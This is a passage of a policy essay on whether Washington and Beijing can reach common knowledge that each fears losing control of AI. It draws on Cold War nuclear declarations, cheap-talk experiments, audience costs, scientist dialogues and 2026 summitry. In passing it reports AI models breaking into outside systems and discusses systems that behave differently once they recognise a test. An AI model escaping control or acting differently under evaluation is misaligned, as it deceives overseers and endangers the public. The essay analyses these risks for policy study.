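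The sentence came from Reagan, who had used it in his State of the Union address in January 1984. In another speech, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he told listeners he had said it "many times". The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had said something similar in 1981. But each side had reasons to doubt the other. The American historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that the Soviet Union thought it could fight and win a nuclear war, and in the early 1980s Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of an American surprise attack.

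In Geneva the two governments issued a single text. The Reagan Library's transcript shows that the leaders then spoke to reporters who already had copies. Each leader could therefore see the other publicly endorse the same words. The full statement (Reagan Library, 1985) contains a long programme of work. The leaders called for early progress towards halving their nuclear arsenals and towards an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. They promised to agree on ways of verifying any treaty and planned regular meetings between their foreign ministers.

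Over the next year, their actions did not always match their words. In 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer keep to the SALT II limits, and a summit in Reykjavik that October broke down over missile defence. But in December 1987 the two leaders signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. At their Moscow summit in 1988 they called the sentence a "solemn conviction", according to an abridged text from Alpha History. START, a treaty reducing long-range weapons, followed in 1991.

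### Five powers, 2022

Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes. The leaders of China, France and Britain joined them on 3 January 2022 in a statement that diplomats from the five countries had prepared in a regular forum, ahead of a conference on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It was again a single text, and China's state news agency published it in full (Beijing Review, *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, 2022). But the leaders did not meet to issue it, and it did not start any particular negotiations. In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022), Moniz and Nunn welcomed it as the first time all five had affirmed the principle together, and added that the leaders now had to give their governments instructions.

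Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after joining the January 2022 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and within a week Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. The invasion was consistent with the declaration because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. The alert was too, since a leader can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still exploit other people's fear of one. Common knowledge of that fear may embolden an aggressor if he concludes that his nuclear rivals will stay out of a conventional war.

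### Lima, 2024

The US and Chinese governments published separate summaries of Biden and Xi's meeting, known as readouts, rather than a joint text. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders said that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under "human control". China's summary made the same point, according to a report in Dawn. Little is public about how the commitment was negotiated, but US and Chinese officials had held talks on AI in Geneva that May, and each country had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations.

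Separate readouts let each government leave out whatever it dislikes, but both included this commitment. Once the readouts were public, each government could see that the other had made the commitment and knew the world could read it. A joint text would also have fixed the exact words, so neither side could later claim to have agreed to something slightly different.

Neither readout defines human control, though. A president who has a few minutes to decide and orders a launch because an AI system reports incoming missiles is still formally in control. The two sides also cannot inspect each other's launch procedures. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

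No evidence has emerged, either before or since the meeting, that either government has let a machine decide on a launch. The commitment was new for China, as the American radio station WUTC (2024) reported. Biden was about to leave office, so it was up to Donald Trump, who met Xi in 2026, to decide whether to build on it.

### Would a cheat make the same promise?

Public words can make it common knowledge that both leaders said something, but not that they meant it. In 1990 Aumann argued that talk should not help even in a stag hunt, where both sides want to cooperate. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain his argument with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope:

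| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt rabbits. She earns 8 if Calliope hunts the stag and 7 if Calliope hunts rabbits too, because she catches more rabbits when she hunts them alone. She would therefore promise to hunt the stag whether or not she meant to. Calliope should hunt the stag only if she is more than seven-eighths sure that Artemis will too, and the promise gives her no reason to be surer because Artemis would make it either way.

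Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do as she said. Artemis's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. If Calliope believes it, Artemis earns 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it, so she has a reason to keep it. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is neither self-signalling nor self-committing.

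In 1988, Joseph Farrell replied to Aumann that the order of events matters. He found Aumann's argument compelling if Artemis chooses what to hunt before she speaks. If she speaks first, the matter is less clear, because if she expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to keep her word. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talking would, in practice, do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate.

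Aumann's objection applies to some stag hunts but not others. In the earlier version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so a defector gains nothing by lying. But in the worked example of an AI race with a 15 per cent danger, a false promise that made the rival pause would be worth 0.85 to a government that meant to race.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, 1997) compared the two kinds of stag hunt. Their 160 subjects in Manchester played ten rounds, each against a different opponent, and in some sessions both players announced their intentions before choosing. Charness (*Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000) ran a similar experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, but let only one player in each pair send a written message. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

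| Experiment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: a defector doesn't care what the other does | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues: a defector gains if the other cooperates | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness: a defector gains; the sender writes, then chooses | 16% | 86% |
| Charness: a defector gains; the sender chooses, then writes | 13% | 38% |

The Manchester results mostly support Aumann. When defectors had something to gain from a lie, players who announced that they would cooperate did so 45 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent in the game without that incentive. Talk also raised the share of pairs in which one player cooperated alone, and earned nothing for it, from 27 to 47 per cent.

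The Barcelona results support Farrell. Messages worked very well when the sender had not yet chosen, and much less reliably when she had. Charness also tried the payoffs that had produced little cooperation in Manchester, and 84 per cent of pairs cooperated. He could not say whether the difference came from having one speaker instead of two, from writing by hand or from the students. A general reluctance to break written promises does not explain it, because when he changed the game to a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate and only one in ten of them did.

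Governments often resemble the senders who chose first. When two leaders make a declaration about AI, each may already have approved years of spending on chips and data centres, and the other will suspect it. A declaration should be more believable if it comes before either government has settled its plans, or with a visible change in them. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich found that in games where talk ought not to be credible, seeing what a partner did in the previous round was more effective than hearing what the partner intended to do.

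### Breaking a public promise

A declaration would no longer be cheap talk if breaking it would hurt the leader who made it. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the harm a leader suffers at home for going back on a public commitment. In 1994 Fearon argued that audience costs make democracies' threats more believable, because voters may punish a president who bluffs.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments within opinion surveys. Americans read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the president stays out, and in another he threatens to intervene and then does nothing. People judged the president more harshly for making an empty threat, and more harshly still if he had escalated it before backing down. According to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy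 and colleagues), 72 per cent of Tomz's respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another, or 61 per cent excluding those who thought him incompetent for misreading the situation.

These results show that voters dislike inconsistency, but not that their dislike would change a leader's decision. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager (2024) points out that Tomz did not compare public disapproval of backing down with disapproval of going to war. A president might sensibly back down and accept some criticism for bluffing if a war would be more unpopular.

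In joint declarations, leaders usually promise restraint rather than make threats. Levy and colleagues tested how about 2,200 people judged a hypothetical president who said the United States would stay out of a conflict and then sent troops. He lost support, but less than a president who failed to carry out a threat. Both could reduce the loss by saying that new information had changed their minds, although this excuse helped less after a broken promise of restraint. A president who abandoned an AI pause would probably have such an excuse, since he could cite intelligence that China was cheating.

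*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined real crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders avoided clear commitments and left themselves loopholes. The public cared more about whether a policy was good than whether it matched what the leader had said, and it cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Threatened authoritarian governments did not reason about American voters as audience cost theory assumes. Supporters of the theory can reply that leaders who fear these costs avoid empty threats, so the costs are seldom observed. But Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed military action punished a leader for not carrying out a threat.

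Their point about loopholes applies strongly to all three declarations. It is hard to see how a leader could be caught breaking a promise never to fight a nuclear war, except by starting one. The phrase "human control" is almost as loose, and a violation would be secret.

The stakes in AI may also be too high for audience costs to matter much. In the worked example, a government that intended to race would refuse to make a false promise only if the audience cost of breaking it exceeded 0.85, or 85 per cent of the value of winning. Few leaders would value losing some public approval that highly. Audience costs would also be lower for Xi than for an elected leader, because he does not face competitive elections and his government has considerable control over what the Chinese public hears about its promises.

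### Credit for the arms treaties

The Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020) calls the 1985 statement an important milestone on the way to ending the Cold War. The timing fits, since the statement endorsed an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles and the INF Treaty followed two years later. But the negotiations began before the statement, which refers to goals the two governments had set in January 1985, before Gorbachev came to power. In 1981 the United States had already proposed abolishing most of these missiles. The main obstacle after Reykjavik was Gorbachev's insistence on linking any such treaty to limits on missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, more than a year after he and Reagan had agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war.

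The sentence may have had more influence inside the Soviet government. Gorbachev repeated it often after he returned home, according to the National Security Archive. Any general who wanted weapons for winning a nuclear war would then have had to contradict his leader. This influence is plausible but hard to prove, because Gorbachev could have overruled his generals without Reagan's signature, and a weak economy gave him other reasons to cut military spending.

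Officials have continued to quote the sentence. In November 2022 the American readout of a meeting between Biden and Xi repeated it and added that both leaders opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. This let Washington associate China with a warning to Russia in words that Putin himself had endorsed. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but fear of the consequences alone could explain that.

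The events of 2022 are also a rough test of what the words can do alone. More countries endorsed them than in 1985, yet no treaty followed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Relations were far worse than in 1985, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that the sentence contributed only a little to the earlier treaties. Changes in Soviet policy and costly signals such as Gorbachev's troop cuts contributed much more. Two leaders who wanted arms control could probably have achieved it without the sentence, though perhaps not without the regular meetings that the same document arranged.

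## Can scientists on both sides build a shared understanding of danger?

Leaders who sign a declaration about a technical danger usually depend on scientists to tell them how serious the danger is. Scientists from rival countries can also meet when their governments are barely speaking, and can say things that officials cannot.

Political scientists call a group of such experts an epistemic community. Haas's (1992) *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field that matters to policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share certain values, a practical goal, beliefs about what causes what, and tests for whether a claim is valid. AI researchers in Beijing and California would come close to this if they agreed that training can teach an AI system to deceive its developers,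 and agreed on which experiments would show that this had happened.

Haas adds that governments want such experts to explain physical or social processes, not to guess at other states' intentions. A scientist can tell the US government how likely an AI system is to escape control without knowing whether the Chinese government is worried about it. To find that out, US officials would have to learn what Chinese scientists think and whether their government listens to them.

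### How a warning could travel

Suppose an American and a Chinese scientist meet and agree that AI systems may soon escape control. They now have common knowledge of each other's views, but their governments don't know about the meeting. Each scientist goes home and briefs officials, so Washington learns what the Chinese scientist thinks and Beijing learns what the American thinks. At a second meeting, the scientists tell each other about these briefings, and each reports the other's briefing to his own government. Washington now knows that Beijing has heard the warning. After a third meeting, it could also know that Beijing knows that Washington has heard it.

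This is the two generals problem again, except that the messages travel more slowly. If each briefing independently has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the people who decide, the chance that both governments receive the first report is 64 per cent. The chance that both receive the first two is 41 per cent, and the chance that both receive all three is 26 per cent.

The scientists can shorten the chain by publishing a joint statement, and the talks behind it can stay private. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), for example, came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing.

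Another way is to include officials in the talks. Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1 and purely unofficial ones Track 2. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) describes a series that falls between the two and had AI on its agenda that August. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, reports that about 40 people attended, including Chinese officials.

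### Pugwash and missile defence

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to a long series of conferences. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing several agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, has paid for talks between American and Chinese AI experts, so it is not a neutral judge of whether such talks work.

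In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and its leaders saw nothing threatening in that. Premier Alexei Kosygin said in 1967 that a system for preventing attack was not a cause of the arms race. Many American scientists had come to think it was. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one side can shoot down 100. If its rival fires everything, 900 missiles get through, so the defence is almost useless. But if the defended side strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, it can shoot down the remaining 100. The rival will therefore see the defence as preparation for an attack and build more missiles.

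Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defences to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, and a smaller Soviet-American study group continued the discussion. The Soviet scientists were sceptical at first, but some changed their minds. In 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

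Emanuel Adler, writing in the same issue as Haas, argued that American specialists developed the idea of arms control, which then spread to the Soviet Union. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista gave more credit to the Soviet participants, because they had to make the case to their own leaders. He also observed that scientists in a centralised state have few ways to reach its leaders, but that policy can change quickly once those leaders are persuaded. This could also be true in China.

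The treaty also has several other explanations. The Moscow system was expensive, and missiles with several warheads could overwhelm it. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based missiles, so it could accept limits without conceding inferiority. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted better relations with the West, especially after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. Soviet leaders also feared that American engineers would build a better defence than the Soviet one. In June 1968, days after the US Senate voted to keep funding an American system, the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss limits.

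These pressures explain the timing better than the scientists' meetings do. A government that feared an American shield could also have wanted the treaty without believing that all such shields are dangerous. A Soviet scientist could also be persuaded without attending the meetings. Andrei Sakharov, whose secret work on nuclear weapons kept him from attending, urged his leaders in 1967 to accept an American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences. The meetings probably made the treaty easier to reach by giving Soviet officials a reason to see their own defence as a problem, but the meetings may not have been necessary.

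It is also hard to say how often such communities succeed. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complains that most of the research focuses narrowly on scientists and single cases. Haas himself accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. He cites John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, in which specialists could agree only on matters far from political conflict, whereas AI is at the centre of the conflict between Washington and Beijing.

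Soviet scientists could check the arithmetic behind the argument about missile defence themselves, so they did not have to trust the Americans. Soviet researchers later did the same for nuclear winter, using computer simulations.

### Two kinds of dialogue on AI

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* reports 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior computer scientists, is the one most like Pugwash. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings, each of which produced a public statement.

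| Meeting | Main point of the statement |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | The world should act together on AI safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | AI development needs "red lines", such as no system copying or improving itself without human approval |
| Venice, 2024 | AI safety is a global public good, and countries should prepare for emergencies together |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Developers should show that advanced systems will stay under human control |

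Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the first three statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the second and third, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Both men took part in the Shanghai dialogue. Anyone who reads the statements can see that some of the most respected scientists in China and the West fear losing control of AI, and that they have told each other so.

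By Haas's definition, these scientists share beliefs about what could cause a catastrophe, but they still lack agreed tests. The Venice statement proposed international funds for research on safety and verification, as Fortune (2024) reported. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a subject that needs research. Without agreed tests, a government can agree that a red line is sensible but deny that its own systems have crossed it. Larger scientific efforts also lack them, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisers include a Chinese nominee but endorse no particular policy.

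The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a different kind of dialogue since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) says the two teams of national security and technology experts have met regularly in neutral countries. A former US under secretary of defense has led the American team, according to Brookings (2025), so its members know how to reach officials.

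Delegates from both countries have published a set of essays on terrorists and criminals who might use AI. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, suggests that Washington and Beijing adopt common safety guidelines, share information about people who try to misuse AI models, and set up emergency hotlines. In a reply, Qi Haotian broadly agrees but wants to start with small steps, such as similar safeguards in each country against chemical and biological misuse. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), which draws on seven years of these talks, also discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons.

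Misuse is easier for two governments to discuss than loss of control because the threat comes from a third party, and both can act against terrorists without slowing their own best AI projects. They might therefore have common knowledge that both fear terrorists with AI, while neither knows whether the other fears the AI itself.

The dialogues also tend to attract different people. China-US Focus notes that most participants in unofficial talks on AI have been foreign-policy and military professionals, with few people from science or industry. IDAIS brings together computer scientists, but they may have less access than those professionals to the officials who would decide on a pause.

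### Did officials listen?

There are some signs that they did. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks had been running for four years when Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. That September the two governments agreed to set up a new official dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

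The channel resembles the hotline that Chan suggested, but many people have had the same idea. An "AI red phone" is also the first recommendation in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The break-ins by American AI models that July could have prompted the agreement without the unofficial talks.

Years of unofficial contact did not make the Geneva talks succeed. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the talks stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts.

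### A letter from one side

Experts can also address governments directly. On 28 July 2026, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow down automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the first day's list, which has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

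The letter publicly showed people who build AI how many others at competing companies shared their worry. However, signatories' comments on the website show considerable disagreement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

But the letter came from only one side, so it gave Beijing evidence that American engineers were worried but gave Washington no evidence about Chinese engineers. Beijing could also see a call to slow down as self-serving if it came from companies about to lose their lead. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) cites a finding that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026.

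### Who speaks for a government?

The Center for American Progress argues that the two governments can discuss slowing down without trusting each other, as long as they understand how severe the danger is. That understanding may be enough to start a conversation, but a pause also depends on what each government expects the other to do.

Scientists' signatures are uncertain evidence of what their government thinks. Suppose Washington sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing fears AI enough to want a pause, and then several eminent Chinese scientists sign a warning. If Beijing wants a pause, it would be 90 per cent likely to let them sign. If it doesn't, it might still be 60 per cent likely to, since it would lose nothing and the warning could slow the Americans down. Washington's estimate should then rise only to 39 per cent. If that 60 per cent were instead 10 per cent, the estimate should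 rise to 79 per cent.

In the worked example, Washington needs 63 per cent confidence when the danger is 15 per cent. Only the stronger evidence would give it that much, and only if a frightened Beijing was at least 80 per cent likely to act on its fear.

American scientists' signatures are even weaker evidence of US policy, because Washington cannot easily stop its scientists from signing statements. A Chinese official who took the employees' letter as a guide to that policy would have been wrong, since six weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause on the grounds that China would not join one.

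Official backing would make the experts' views more informative. At a Brookings event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries compare methods for assessing loss-of-control risks and for testing systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. But James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought the two sides saw the risks too differently, and had too little data, for arms control to be a suitable model.

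Technical exchanges could supply some of that data. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each government send senior officials and technical experts together. The officials might still disagree about what the evidence meant, but each government would know that the other had received the warning.

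## Do Washington and Beijing know that the other fears losing control of AI?

A rival should be able to learn more about a government's fears from official statements than from the signatures of that country's scientists. By early December 2026, Xi Jinping had said several times that AI must stay under human control, while Donald Trump had mostly dismissed the danger. Their governments had also agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for incidents, so each can now see that the other thinks the risks are worth discussing. It is much less clear that either knows whether the other fears losing control of its own AI. The most prominent American statement about a pause is that China would not join one.

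### What each government says it fears

According to the Center for American Progress, Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and always under human control at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. He repeated the point at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the US and Chinese leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi said it again when they met in Shenzhen in November.

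When Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, he may have been thinking of a system that resists being switched off, or of companies and users doing things with AI that the party cannot supervise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has noted that the Chinese have many definitions of "loss of control". The official Chinese account of the September talks, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), puts Xi's remark directly after a call to prevent the "misuse and abuse of AI", which are dangers that come from people.

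Trump has given two different reasons for resisting curbs on AI. He called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which he could say even if he feared losing control of AI.

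His administration has acted as if it feared some danger from AI. The Center for American Progress describes a secret licensing system for the most advanced American models. Export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These measures slowed American companies and cost them money in the middle of a race, which makes them better evidence of fear than a speech. But limits on release mainly address what users might do with a model. They would not stop a model from escaping before release, and the models that broke into outside systems in July were internal. Because the rules are secret, Beijing can't read them to learn which danger Washington had in mind.

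Each government may also be more afraid of the other's AI than of its own. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders probably see the greatest risk in an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" because people use them in cyberattacks, and has said an American lead is the best defence against them.

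Tan's "saviour premium" implies that fear of this kind would not support a pause. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, each government sees a 5 per cent chance that its own AI would escape and a 25 per cent chance that its rival's would, instead of 15 per cent for both. Each would still put the chance of a catastrophe at 15 per cent if both raced. But racing while the other paused would now be worth 0.50 to each, compared with 0 for a joint pause, so both would race.

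### What each says about the other

Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was predicting what China would do, which leaves open what he thinks China fears. If he believes that Beijing isn't afraid, evidence of the danger might change Beijing's mind and then his. If he believes that Beijing is afraid but expects an American race, Washington would have to show that it was willing to stop. If he believes that Beijing wants to win at any risk, neither evidence of the danger nor American willingness to stop would help.

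The Center for American Progress sees some hope in the remark, since a refusal that rests on China's behaviour might change if China cooperated. Other statements by Bessent are less encouraging. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Taken literally, this makes defeat about as bad as catastrophe. In the worked example, a government with those values would race alone unless it put the danger above 50 per cent.

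By speaking in public, Bessent also gave Beijing good reason to expect the United States to race. Rendall and colleagues warned that American talk of a race could push China into one, which would make Bessent's prediction come true even if he was wrong about what Chinese leaders wanted.

Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the post set out two principles: the governments should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and the United States should prove that any rules would bind its own companies. CCTV attacked Anthropic by name and asked why Washington did not investigate such companies before asking China to restrict its models.

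The post suggests that Beijing suspects Washington of using safety as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies. Beijing also seems to regard some of the threats as real, because the post raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. But Beijing could disown a broadcaster's post more easily than a speech by Xi, so American officials could reasonably wonder how much of it he would stand behind.

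### One agreement in two versions

Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned talks as the first official ones solely on AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent led the American side in the first round, held in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using the trade consultations made it easy for officials to meet, but it also put AI on the same agenda as tariffs, where either side might treat a safety measure as something to trade.

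Each government published its own text of the results at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the relevant lines of both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the dialogue** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree "on the establishment" of it |
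| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts match so closely that the two governments must have worked from shared wording. The obvious difference is what they call AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the State Council's text uses "AI" in every line, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

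This may only be courtesy to a president who likes the term. But researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than today's. If the two governments ever negotiated a limit on it, they would first have to agree on whether they meant that or existing AI.

Neither passage mentions loss of control, human control or a slower pace of development. Before the summit, the Center for American Progress proposed five results. The governments agreed to one, an emergency channel, and partly to another, a series of regular meetings. Their texts on AI don't include the other three: a definition of a genuine security threat, a commitment to publish safety research, and a joint statement by the presidents that they feared losing control. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) shows that Beijing presented the talks partly as a way to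 promote AI.

The White House also set a limit on how far the talks could go. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese reader could take this to mean that the White House had already ruled out any binding restraint.

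Stan and Berkowitz both point out that nobody has said what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. These gaps affect what each side can learn from silence. Suppose Washington sees a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in China in a given month. If, under an agreed definition, Beijing would report 90 per cent of such incidents, a month of silence would lower Washington's estimate to about 2 per cent. If the definition was so loose that Beijing would report only 30 per cent of them, silence would lower it only to about 15 per cent.

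### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". This is the closest a senior American official has come to Xi's language. The plan also resembles the modest technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander recommended in July in place of arms control. But Bessent added that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and the plan included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

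On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they held hands and briefly hugged, but they left the dispute over chips unresolved.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

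In the Chinese account, Xi's remarks on AI don't mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language version of the official summary, Xi said that the two countries should increase contact and coordination, prevent the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The two accounts are compatible, since a general commitment to human control would cover weapons. But Beijing could later say, truthfully, that Xi had only stated a general principle.

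The Biden-Xi affirmation of 2024 concerned only nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their summaries. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more decisions, but it rests on one American official's account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's wording is vague, since he didn't say which actions are "major" or whether an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved".

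It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November, and neither government seems to have announced a separate round since. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. A missed date would not mean much by itself, but the date was the one part of the September agreement that outsiders could easily check.

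Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting, because the leaders still have to settle the future of their trade truce.

### What the two governments can now take for granted

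The table sorts some of the main propositions by how close they are to being common knowledge between the governments.

| Proposition | Public evidence | Common knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| AI carries risks worth official talks | Matching texts from both governments | Very nearly |
| Each should hear about the other's serious AI incidents | Matching texts, with no definition of "incident" | In principle only |
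| Humans should be involved in major military decisions | Bessent's account, and Xi's general remarks about human control | Not established |
| Each fears that its own AI could escape | Ambiguous statements and actions on both sides | No |
| Each would pause if the other did | Bessent's statement that China would not | No |

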